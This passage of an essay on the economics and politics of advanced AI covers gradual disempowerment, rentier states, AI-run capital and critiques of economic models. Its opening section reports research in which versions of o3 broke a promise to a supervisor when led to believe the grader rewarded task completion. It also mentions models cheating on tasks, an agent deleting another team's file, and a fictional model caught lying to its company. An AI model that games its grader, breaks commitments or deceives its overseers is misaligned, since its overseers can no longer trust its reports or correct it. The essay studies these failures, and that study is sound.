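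A low rate of cheating is reassuring only if the model behaves well for the right reason. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The model may learn to do whatever scores well rather than what its developers intend. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the effect of what a model believes its grader rewards from the effect of what it believes its developer wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty,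 while the other's described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke its promise if the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

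The late version looks more trustworthy than the early one with a grader that supposedly rewards honesty, but it breaks its promise nearly every time with the opposite grader. An ordinary honesty test could therefore rank the two versions in the wrong order.

This result suggests how markets could influence what AI pursues. If companies design graders to reward what customers pay for, models may learn to seek the grader's approval even when their developers want something else. That is a much weaker claim than O'Neill and colleagues' claim that AI would learn to pursue economic growth.

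Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run and mostly short, simple tasks. The versions they tested had no safety training, so the 87 percent does not estimate how often the released o3 lies. The method may also stop working on more capable models if they detect that the false beliefs were planted.

None of these measurements gives the probability that a superintelligence would be aligned. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the reasonable view that minor cheating is a warning about behaviour when the stakes are higher. But good behaviour on minor tasks does not show that a system would behave well at higher stakes, because a capable system might behave well until it had more to gain. Very rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. To be 95 percent confident that serious failures occur in fewer than one task in a million,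 testers would need about three million runs without a serious failure. Even then, they could count only the failures they recognised, and people may be unable to spot a flaw in a superintelligence's design for a power grid.

Each failure can also become more harmful even if the failure rate stays the same. AISI warns in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

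### The case for separating the questions anyway

Sytsma studies growth separately from alignment. Separating questions in this way is common in economics, and it is a sound way to study how obedient AI would affect wages. But it can mislead if the conditions that make alignment likely also change the economy.

Suppose AI companies are equally likely to race or to coordinate. If they race, alignment succeeds 40 percent of the time, and success makes the economy ten times its current size. If they coordinate, alignment succeeds 90 percent of the time, but success makes the economy only six times its current size. If alignment succeeds, there is a 69 percent chance that the companies coordinated, and expected output is 7.2 times today's level. A forecaster who assumes both a race and successful alignment would predict tenfold growth, the less likely of the two successful outcomes. Forecasters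 can treat alignment separately from institutions if they state which institutions they are assuming and check that alignment could plausibly succeed under them.

Commercial pressure also rewards reliable AI, since few businesses want an agent that deletes their files. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies compete hard for customers, which is some evidence against the view that competition and profit only work against safety. But customers mainly reward reliability they can see and benefit from. For example, the agent that deleted another team's file may well have satisfied the person who wanted more space.

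Capable AI may also speed up alignment research. If it does so as much as it speeds up the development of new models, safety research need not fall behind. Much depends on whether people can check the results. Højmark and colleagues tested their method for detecting whom a model favours by training models to favour the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders, then checking whether the method identified the right one. It mostly did, although the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four sets of tasks. AI systems could propose thousands of other detection methods, and researchers could test each in the same way. Where no such test exists, an AI that had learned to please its grader might produce safety research that was convincing but wrong.

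## Whether people keep power when AI is aligned but their work is not needed

Even if researchers solve technical alignment, people could gradually lose control of their societies. A government that mistreats its people today risks losing workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and replaces the soldiers, the government no longer faces that risk, even if each AI system faithfully follows its instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument for the economy, culture and the state.

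*Gradual Disempowerment* uses "alignment" more broadly than most AI researchers do, to mean the degree to which a system, whether an AI model or a whole economy, satisfies what people want. It claims that every AI system could do its own task as requested while the economy and the state drift away from what people want. The argument does not require AI systems to plot or their abilities to jump suddenly. In a comment on a critical forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit described the AI he has in mind as one that does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that is "not egregiously bad". That is close to technical alignment, so the argument applies directly to forecasts that assume alignment is solved.

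### What people's work has secured

People steer the economy partly on purpose, through boycotts, strikes and choosing where to shop, but most of their influence is unintended. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP. A café has a reason to sell coffee people like because they have money to pay for it, and they have money mainly because employers need their work. Once employers prefer AI to human workers, less money reaches people, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

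Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace people with AI even if their managers have doubts. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas an employee takes years to train, and the firm must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision will also be slower than a rival that doesn't. The prospect of automation can itself speed up the process, because students avoid learning skills they expect AI to take over.

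Culture has also depended on people, because until now ideas could spread only through human minds. This limited how harmful an idea could become. For example, a creed that required its followers to stop eating would die out with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas, so in future an idea could spread widely even if it ruined the people who believed it.

The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading because they found it entertaining. The example shows that machines can help preserve a cultural pattern, but it does not show that such patterns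 can thrive without a human audience.

Governments have needed people for money, administration and force. Taxes on wages give a government a reason to want educated and healthy workers. Officials can decline to enforce an unjust rule, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Technical alignment would weaken this last protection, since an army of perfectly obedient machines would not refuse such an order.

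Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because GDP would be growing fast and public services might be improving.

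### How a loss in one place spreads

If wages disappear, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the burden onto the state. People would have an income, but they would depend on the government for it, while the government would no longer depend on taxing them. This would give the state a new hold over the citizens who are supposed to control it.

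A wealth fund would make some difference because, as Trammell and Ho point out, the state could also influence firms as a shareholder. But a fund, like a basic income, relies on citizens controlling the state.

Companies can also use money to change politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing government policy and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same with much larger profits, and each political success would bring in more money. Governments would hesitate to slow automation for fear of falling behind other countries.

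The critic who wrote the forum post asked why these links would not work in people's favour. If people start out with money, votes and cultural influence, they could use each to protect the others. The links would therefore erode human control only if something else weakened it first, most plausibly the loss of wages and tax revenue.

### Evidence from states that live on oil

Some governments live on income from a resource such as oil, so they depend little on their people's work and gain little revenue from better schools. Political scientists call them rentier states. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that AI will put most governments in a similar position. They argue that powerful organisations invest in people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten their rulers through elections or revolt.

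Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to provide a share of revenue elsewhere similar to oil's in those two countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had arrived.

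*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, argues that AI that replaces labour would reduce society's incentive to care about people at all, while making existing powers more effective and harder to dislodge. The essay stresses that this is the main worry, rather than inequality between people.

Oil states have a mixed record of providing for their people. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats build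 welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

Norway has done better still, with a wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Another study that Drago and Laine cite finds that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not.

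These cases suggest that no longer needing people's taxes is not enough to make a government neglect them. The threat of revolt and the quality of existing institutions also matter a great deal. This is encouraging for established democracies, but less so for people in autocracies, because AI could also remove the threat of revolt. Oil states, by contrast, still need human soldiers, police and officials. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

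The comparison with oil may overstate the danger because several companies can offer similar AI systems, whereas a government can control an oilfield. Competition could hold down the AI companies' profits. Most of the gains would then go to the businesses that use AI, and a government might have to deal with many taxpayers instead of a few. Ordinary people would still need to own some of those businesses to benefit directly.

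### An elite that needs nobody

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho draws the most extreme conclusion from the loss of mutual dependence. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he describes a worst case in which only a few people control AI. He calls it a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences.

In Carvalho's scenario, rivalry with China leads the American government to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, finance them, limit competition between them and protect their secrets. The companies and the security state merge into what he calls the "AI complex", which then absorbs much of the rest of the economy, partly by buying suppliers and customers. It can also exploit firms that depend on it. Suppose a company saves $10 million a year by replacing its staff with AI that costs $2 million. Once the staff have gone, the supplier can raise its price to $9 million, and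 the company will probably pay because rehiring would cost more.

This part of the scenario depends on advanced AI staying expensive and hard to copy. Carvalho thought this became less certain when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025. But his argument about democracy does not require a few companies to dominate AI.

Carvalho bases that argument on the history of the welfare state. European elites shared wealth and power in the 19th and 20th centuries partly because they feared strikes and revolution, and they supported schools and hospitals partly because they needed capable workers. With AI and robots, elites would need neither workers nor public goodwill. AI surveillance would also make protest harder. He cites research showing that Chinese local governments respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce it.

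Rich families might even stop taking part in the wider economy. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays workers and taxes, and spends the profit on food, clothing and staff. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots, which would farm its land and run its household. The family would sell nothing, so the state would have no transactions to tax. GDP could fall even if the family lived better, because GDP mostly counts goods and services that people sell.

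Such families would still need land, energy, minerals and somebody to defend their property. A government could tax the land, energy and minerals as long as it kept the power to collect. Carvalho's scenario is therefore most plausible if the rich control the state's machines as well as their own.

He adds that people could become unnecessary sooner than improvements in AI alone would suggest. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode performed at the level of the median entrant in programming contests, and its successor beat 85 percent of entrants. Students who read about this may decide not to learn programming, which would leave the next generation of programmers weaker and easier to replace. He proposes competition policy that limits economic control, national AI systems outside the United States, and stronger democratic institutions, including some legislators chosen by lottery.

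### Owners with honest advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would lose power. The post is a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, and several of the paper's authors wrote long replies.

The critic argues on economic grounds that people as a group would stay rich, although some would own far more than others. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies should push those wages down to the cost of computing, leaving the systems little to save. If they still earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50 percent and give the revenue to people.

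People could then use their money to influence culture. AI might produce most films, news and friendly conversation, but human customers would decide what to pay for. People who chose harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who did well.

The critic also finds it hard to see how the leaders of powerful states and AI companies could lose control. They would be few enough to negotiate with one another, and if alignment were solved, they could ask truthful AI advisers where current policies were heading. The process would also be slow, giving people time to respond. The critic concludes that there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment, but guesses that they are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

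This figure is a guess. It is also little reassurance to most people, because the more likely danger is that a small group keeps power and everyone else loses it. One of the paper's authors replied that a risk can be worth considering even if others are more likely.

Kulveit's reply focuses on ownership. He argues that index funds may miss much of the growth during rapid technological change, and that property and taxes depend on the state enforcing them. Another reply adds that people can currently live on their wages if they lose everything else, whereas a person who lives entirely on investments may starve if those investments disappear.

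Kulveit also disputes the claim about culture, arguing that paying customers decide what sells but culture helps form their preferences. His example is anonymous social media accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though the people who run them have almost no money. The critic replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. Others answered that owners already publish clickbait because it pays, and may not care what it does to readers.

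The replies about honest advisers are partly persuasive. Political leaders often choose bad advisers even when good ones are available. Arguing against his own view, the critic also suggests that companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery or honest systems make the company look bad. He does not think this is very likely, since AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and employees would want accurate answers for themselves.

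Even a leader who believed the warning might ignore it. One of the paper's authors imagines people accepting the deal "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", after which their AI takes over. If enough people accepted, the rest might have to do the same to keep up. The critic considers this misalignment, because the owner could have chosen an AI that represented human interests, while his opponent considers it a bad choice by someone whose technology works well. The opponent's description matters more for an economic forecast, because assuming that the technology works does not rule out that choice.

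### Whose orders the state's AI follows

Writers also disagree about what it means to align a government's AI. Suppose a president orders the tax agency's AI to stop auditing a friend. If the AI follows the agency's rules and refuses, the president has less control than his title suggests. If it obeys, he gains personal power that human officials would have resisted. Kulveit argues that aligning AI with institutions could leave people approving decisions they no longer make, while aligning it with individual leaders could turn a republic into a dictatorship.

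He compares the first outcome to the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors began collecting customs for the king in about the 13th century, when the king had a large say in setting duties and could spend the money. The agency still collects taxes in the king's name, but today's king has neither power.

Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Those kings also lost power to other people, who had their own money and soldiers. The history therefore supports the idea that someone can keep a formal title after losing the power that came with it, but it is weak evidence that everyone could quietly lose power at the same time.

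### How AI-run organisations could come to own most capital

If AI-run organisations can own capital for themselves and save slightly more than people do, they could eventually hold most wealth. Suppose they start with 1 percent of all capital, earn 30 percent a year and reinvest everything. People own the other 99 percent and earn the same return but spend a fifth of it, so their capital grows by only 24 percent a year.

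The ratio of AI-owned to human-owned capital starts at 1/99 and grows by a factor of 1.30/1.24 each year. The two are equal after t years, where

t = ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.24) ≈ 97

The AI-run share would be only 3 percent after 25 years and 10 percent after 50, so the change might look unimportant for decades. Human wealth would also grow by 24 percent a year throughout, which fits the description of relative disempowerment. No real economy could grow this fast for a century, but the result depends on the gap between the growth rates, not on the 30 percent itself.

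| Return that AI-run organisations reinvest | Return that people reinvest | Time for the AI-run share to rise from 1 percent to half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 24 points | 97 years |
| 30 points | 29 points | 595 years |
| 27 points, after a 10 percent tax | 24 points | 192 years |
| 24 points, after a 20 percent tax | 24 points | never |

The taxed cases assume that the government gives the revenue to people who spend it. The critic's tax of more than 50 percent would shrink the AI-run share, so the arithmetic supports him as long as people control a government that can collect the tax.

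The calculation also assumes that nobody owns the AI-run organisations. When an ordinary company reinvests its profits, its shareholders become richer, even if AI makes every decision. The critic sees no reason why competition would favour businesses without owners, since an owner can let AI run a business without any oversight and still keep the proceeds.

There are several other ways in which AI-run organisations could end up with capital:

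- Legislators could let companies without human owners hold property, perhaps because voters had come to sympathise with AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues propose restricting AI ownership of assets, and the critic would want a human owner unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.
- A founder could leave a fortune to a charitable foundation with AI managers and fixed instructions. The managers would be obeying a person, but one who was dead.
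- People could remain the legal owners but lose any practical ability to direct or spend the money, as the British king did with customs revenue.

The foundation is the easiest case to imagine, because it requires little change in the law and the AI would not have to disobey anyone. If an American foundation earned a 30 percent return and paid out only the usual minimum of 5 percent of its assets, it could reinvest about 25 percent, slightly more than the people in the example do.

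### Democracy without workers

Trammell and Patel argue that democracy could survive after people's work has lost most of its value. They are responding to the theory that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organise. This theory suggests that if AI takes away people's economic power, they will lose political power too.

Trammell and Patel argue that people can have power either because production needs them or because they can destroy things. AI may give many more people the ability to do great damage, for example by engineering a virus. A worker who demanded $100,000 a year for not releasing one would be committing a crime, but Trammell and Patel call this a political obstacle, not a technological one. They hope for a system in which people have enough of this power to demand a say in how laws are written, but not enough to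 devastate the world.

They compare the change to physical fitness. People once stayed fit through their work, and when that work disappeared, they went to the gym instead of bringing back heavy labour. Similarly, societies might have to maintain people's political power deliberately once it stopped being a by-product of employment.

Trammell and Patel are right that people could have power without being useful at work. But the power to destroy is a poor basis for democracy, because it favours whoever is most willing to use it rather than whoever has the most support. Developers also train AI to refuse to help with weapons, and a state with reliable AI surveillance could detect many threats early. The kill switches that Trammell and Ho discuss would be closer to a strike than to blackmail.

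The timing of redistribution also matters. Trammell and Patel warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default, but they expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, partly because voters regard inherited wealth as less fair than high wages. The critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a government could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the income. People would then depend less on later governments for their living.

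### A good ending that depends on a committee

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how alignment could succeed and still leave a few people in control. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to two possible endings. In the "race" ending, misaligned AI kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6 to 4 to slow down after signs that OpenBrain's best model is working against the company. Researchers catch the model lying, shut it down, build more transparent systems and eventually produce an aligned superintelligence.

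The slowdown also concentrates power. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses an emergency law to shut down the main American competitors' projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president, must approve any change to the AI's goals. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which stops any one of them from plotting in secret but does not protect the public from the committee as a whole.

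In the story, the committee uses its power fairly well. It releases the AI to the public, and rapid growth and prosperity follow. In a growth model that assumed alignment, this ending would count as a success, but so would one in which the committee kept ruling for its own benefit, as long as output was the same.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend the slowdown ending. In a passage quoted in the forum post *AI 202X*, they say it makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment. The post also quotes the questions the committee faces once its AI works: whether the AI should balance the interests of all humans or only of Americans, and whether each committee member's view should get equal weight.

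*AI 2027* also describes some safeguards against a takeover by such a group. If developers can align AI with particular people, they can probably also train it to follow the law. Military AI could refuse to join a coup, and wide access to AI advisers would keep one faction from getting much better political advice than everyone else. Somebody with power would have to choose these measures, perhaps out of fear that a rival would otherwise seize control.

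In 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan that it does recommend. In the plan, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the plan, describe a cautious decade spent solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the changes reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the proposals include more transparency from AI laboratories and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. Spreading power this way would make a takeover by one committee harder, but it would not by itself give ordinary people any leverage over the companies and governments that shared the power. More competitors could also increase the pressure to hand decisions to AI.

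## Whether property, preferences and other economic premises survive

Most models of an automated economy leave today's political institutions and much else unchanged. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that economists let a few numbers change after AGI but keep the basic structure of a human economy. He considers most of their work on the subject "irrelevant or actively misleading", and thinks people who rely on it would be less confused if they admitted they didn't know.

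Kulveit says the mathematics is usually right. But an economist has to reduce a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and Kulveit thinks the choice of how to do so largely determines the conclusions. So many models are possible that an economist with different intuitions could have found one with different results. Kulveit worries most about premises so basic that economists rarely think to list them.

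### What obedient AI could change

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people alongside far more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents, who can change what she wants by pressure, but also just by explaining consequences or showing her something new. Suppose a company's obedient AI companion spends a year making a user fond of a service that costs $40 a month, so that the monthly value she places on it rises from $10 to $60. By her old preferences, each payment makes her $30 worse off, and by her new ones, $20 better off. The company's sales are the same either way, so a forecast of output can still hold while the claim that growth makes people better off becomes doubtful. Forecasts of who ends up with the wealth could change too. In Trammell and Patel's forecast, it goes to the most patient savers only if they stay patient, and an AI adviser might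 persuade them to spend.

Kulveit suggests that the law might have to protect adults' minds much as it now protects children's, in which case economists could no longer assume that people know their own interests. One commenter partly agreed, but pointed out that many countries already restrict addictive products and remain largely liberal.

In standard models, only people consume. Kulveit argues that if AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending should count as consumption. Obedient AI could have a similar effect. In the comments, he gave the example of a philanthropist's foundation whose AI managers pursue scientific progress and reinvest the income, and keep doing so even if the founder changes his mind. If output rose tenfold and foundations like this used 60 percent of it, everyone else would be left with only four times today's output.

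Economists also tend to assume that owners keep what they own. Kulveit notes that a property right is often just a row in a database maintained by a state or company, and that the state enforces the right. A government whose police and land registry ran on obedient AI could change the rows without anyone's cooperation. If there were even a 2 percent chance each year that it would confiscate large fortunes, a fortune would have only a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years. That risk would undermine predictions about dynasties and trusts. Confiscation wouldn't necessarily reduce output, though, because a government that seized the robots could keep them running and reinvest the proceeds.

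To model competition, economists need to count the competitors, which is hard if AI systems can copy themselves, merge or split. Suppose a product costs $20 to make, the keenest buyer would pay $100, and sales rise steadily as the price falls. In a textbook model, a monopolist charges $60, while four companies that each decide how much to produce end up with a price of $36. If all four gave that decision to copies of the same AI system, each copy might correctly predict that the others would limit production, and the price could rise towards $60. Each copy would be serving its own company well, and owners would gain at customers' expense, although the economy could still grow quickly. One version of Thompson's argument that a misaligned AI might spare people would also weaken, because it depends on rival AIs not colluding.

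The size of firms could also change. The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that companies exist because giving instructions to staff is sometimes cheaper than finding, bargaining with and checking outside suppliers. If a job costs $10 to coordinate in-house and $12 to buy in, a company keeps it in-house. If AI cuts these costs to $1 in-house and 50 cents outside, the company buys it in. But AI could also raise these costs. One commenter expected more fraud, citing a simulated contest between AI-run businesses in which a rival asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recommend good suppliers and it passed on the contact details of scammers. If short-lived contracts between AI agents replaced large companies, this would affect redistribution, because a public wealth fund would have fewer lasting shares to buy.

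The last premise is that capital and labour are distinct. AI blurs the distinction because people can manufacture and own it like capital, but it learns and makes decisions like a worker. Kulveit points out that slave economies raise the same difficulty. Suppose people earn 5 percent of income, AI systems bring in 75 percent and other machines 20 percent. Labour's share is 5 percent if AI counts as capital and 80 percent if it counts as labour. Human workers earn the same 5 percent in both cases, so the forecast of a falling labour share survives as long as it refers to human labour. Who receives the 75 percent depends on whether somebody owns the AI.

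### Ten premises and 0.6 percent

Kulveit calls a consideration crucial if it can reverse a result. He imagines an analysis that makes assumptions about ten such considerations, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, and concludes that the analysis holds in 0.6 percent of possible worlds. This calculation treats the ten assumptions as independent, and its result depends heavily on the 60 percent figure.

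| Chance that each premise holds | Chance that all ten hold, if independent | Chance that all ten hold, if they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 80% | 11% | 80% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% |

Economic premises are unlikely to be independent, because several rest on the same institutions. A state that answers to its citizens is more likely to enforce property rights, limit manipulation and break up cartels. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that such a state survives, and that each premise has a 95 percent chance of holding if it does and a 7.5 percent chance if it doesn't. Each premise still has a 60 percent chance overall, but all ten hold together in 36 percent of cases.

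Premises can also conflict, which makes their joint probability lower than the product of their individual probabilities. Kulveit's example is an economist who relies on comparative advantage to protect wages but also treats AI as capital that anyone can replicate. Cheap copies of AI remove most of that protection, so an optimistic wage forecast that needs both premises may have almost no chance of being right.

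The calculation also assumes that every failed premise reverses the conclusion, although Kulveit's definition requires only that it *can*. If a failed premise reversed the conclusion a quarter of the time, each premise would have a 10 percent chance of reversing it, and the conclusion would have a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten. The result also depends on how the premises are divided. A critic could split secure property into honest courts, accurate registries and loyal police, assign each a 60 percent probability, and lower the conclusion's overall probability without any new evidence.

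Kulveit presents the 60 percent as a hypothetical, not an estimate, and his practical advice doesn't depend on it. He accepts narrow models with a clearly stated scope, and broad analyses that start with property and also cover government and military technology when the question requires it. He objects to presenting a narrow model as a broad one. In his experience, the summaries and social media posts that most people read leave out the careful conditions stated in the paper.

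### Whether a disclaimer would do

One commenter was disappointed not to find a clear example of an economic model whose conclusions fail once AI systems consume things or influence what people want. The commenter thought forecasts of explosive growth and a shrinking labour share would still hold in both cases.

The commenter is largely right about those two forecasts. Restrepo finds that labour's share falls to zero as computing power grows, and this doesn't depend on who owns the computers. In RAND's model, an extra agent adds the same output regardless of who consumes it. Growth might even be faster if AI-run foundations held much of the capital, because they would reinvest nearly everything. Insecure property rights are a bigger threat to growth, since private owners who expect confiscation have less reason to invest.

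Kulveit replied with two examples, Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which predicts small gains over ten years, and Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to criticise both, and he endorsed six of its points about the second, most of which *Dos Capital* had also covered. The commenter reduced the six points to two worries, that AI might be misaligned and that law, markets or democracy might break down. The commenter concluded that Trammell should mention that he assumes neither will happen, but doesn't need to list ten premises.

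Kulveit disagreed, because an argument about distribution has to specify whom the AI is aligned with. In his example, the philanthropist's foundation has obedient AI and breaks no law, yet enough foundations like it could leave people owning close to none of the capital. The short disclaimer would therefore also need to say that living people continue to control capital and receive its income. That addition would be adequate for a forecast of output, but in an essay about who will own the wealth, it would assume a large part of the answer.

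Kulveit also put rough odds on the central premises holding if AI develops as he expects, at about 1 in 100 for Trammell's essay and 1 in 1,000 for Acemoglu's paper, or possibly lower. Ten independent premises would give these odds if each had a 63 percent chance of holding in Trammell's case and a 50 percent chance in Acemoglu's. The odds are personal judgements about the premises, not the conclusions. Acemoglu's conclusion is more vulnerable than Trammell's, because a forecast of small gains over ten years fails if AI becomes far more capable in that time, whatever happens to property or preferences.

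Kulveit named Anton Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids these mistakes. Another commenter considered Korinek and Suh's paper on the transition to AGI a better example of the problem, because wages collapse in it but it doesn't discuss whether society could remain stable if people earned too little to live on. Korinek does raise questions about control and people's need for an income in his lectures, so both descriptions are partly true.

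Kulveit ends his essay by asking modellers whether AIs are agents, how AI consumption enters the model, whether AIs own capital, and what system of government would fit the economy they describe. Trammell and Patel's essay implies answers to all four: AI entrepreneurs act as agents, they consume and own nothing, and some state enforces human property rights for generations. Readers would learn more from two sentences stating these answers than from a general warning about alignment.

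Academic publishing gives economists little reason to question such premises. Jakub Growiec, who wrote the model of p(doom) with Klaus Prettner, agreed in a comment with most of Kulveit's essay and called publishing papers on transformative AI "a nightmare". He wrote that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups, so an economist can publish a small change to an established model much more easily than a new one.

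### Whether economics training is to blame

In a 2025 post, *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that economics courses teach people to stop asking sensible questions about AGI, such as what it will want and who will hold power. He says that people who have seen films about robots do ask these questions.

- The words "labour" and "capital" encourage economists to picture AGI as a machine tool, when it could found companies and learn new skills as people do.
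- Economists expect markets to settle down. They teach that a growing workforce finds new work to do, and that products become cheaper as factories make more of them. AGI would be a worker and a product at once, so each system could keep earning while the next one became cheaper to build, and production would keep accelerating.
- Economists use GDP to measure change, although a cheap invention can transform life without adding much to GDP.
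- Economists study trade that benefits both sides more than killing people and taking what they own, which is sometimes the more profitable choice.

Byrnes's argument about markets is too strong. As a commenter replied, supply can equal demand at every moment while both grow, and economists have long studied economies in which this happens. Erdil and Besiroglu derive explosive growth from an ordinary production function. Thompson's model, in which an AI chooses between buying zinc and stealing it, shows that economists can analyse theft with their usual methods.

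His point about GDP is stronger, and he supported it in the comments with an example from slavery. Food for slaves presumably counted as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor, whereas food that paid labourers buy counts as consumption. Abolition could therefore raise measured GDP even if everyone went on producing and eating the same things. The same problem would arise with AI. If an economy makes goods worth 100 for people and uses electricity worth 50 to run its AI workers, GDP is 100. If the AI systems earned wages and bought the electricity themselves, GDP would be 150.

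Economists disagreed about how fair the post was. Growiec wrote that it described almost exactly how he felt when talking to colleagues, who tend to assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool. *How Econ 101 makes us blinder on trade, morals, jobs with AI*, a follow-up by someone who has taught economics for five years, adds that introductory courses still present trade mainly as a gain for everybody. Another commenter called the post uncharitable, arguing that most economists, like most other academics, doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the next decade, and that a growing number now work seriously on the subject. Byrnes conceded that he might have overdone the tone and said he would write "worse" instead of "dumber" next time. But he insisted that many economists have a blind spot rather than a different timeline, because anyone who expected superintelligence within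 50 years would organise much of their thinking around it.

In *Taking AGI Literally Bananas*, the economist Cunningham (2026) describes such a blind spot in himself. He writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen, and that the world would "go bananas" if it did.

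This supports Byrnes's description more than his explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public had the same median forecast for American growth as the economists. If economics courses were the main cause, the economists' forecast should have been lower than the other groups'. Byrnes accepts that many computer scientists and neuroscientists make similar mistakes.

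### Hardware and software instead of capital and labour

Growiec has tried to rebuild the production function. In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026), a set of lecture slides, he starts from the idea that all production needs physical action and instructions for carrying it out. He calls anything that performs the action hardware and anything that supplies the instructions software:

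Output = F(L + K, H + Ψ)

Hardware is human physical labour L plus physical capital K, which includes robots and computers. Software is human cognitive work H plus digital software Ψ (psi), which includes AI. The inputs within each pair are substitutes, since a crane can replace muscles and a program can replace a clerk. Hardware and software are complements, because neither produces anything without the other.

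The scarcer of hardware and software earns most of the income. Suppose an economy has 100 units of hardware, all of it machines, and its people supply 10 units of software. If X is total hardware, S is total software and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, output can be written as 2/(1/X + 1/S). The table shows what happens when AI adds software but nobody builds more hardware.

| Software from AI | Output | Hardware's share of income | People's share | People's total pay |
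|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 9% | 91% | 16.5 |
| 90 | 100 | 50% | 5% | 5 |
| 9,990 | 198 | 99% | 0.001% | 0.002 |

People do well as long as human thinking limits production. Once AI removes that limit, most income eventually goes to the owners of computers and robots. By then, better software barely raises output, so the economy can grow only as fast as it adds hardware.

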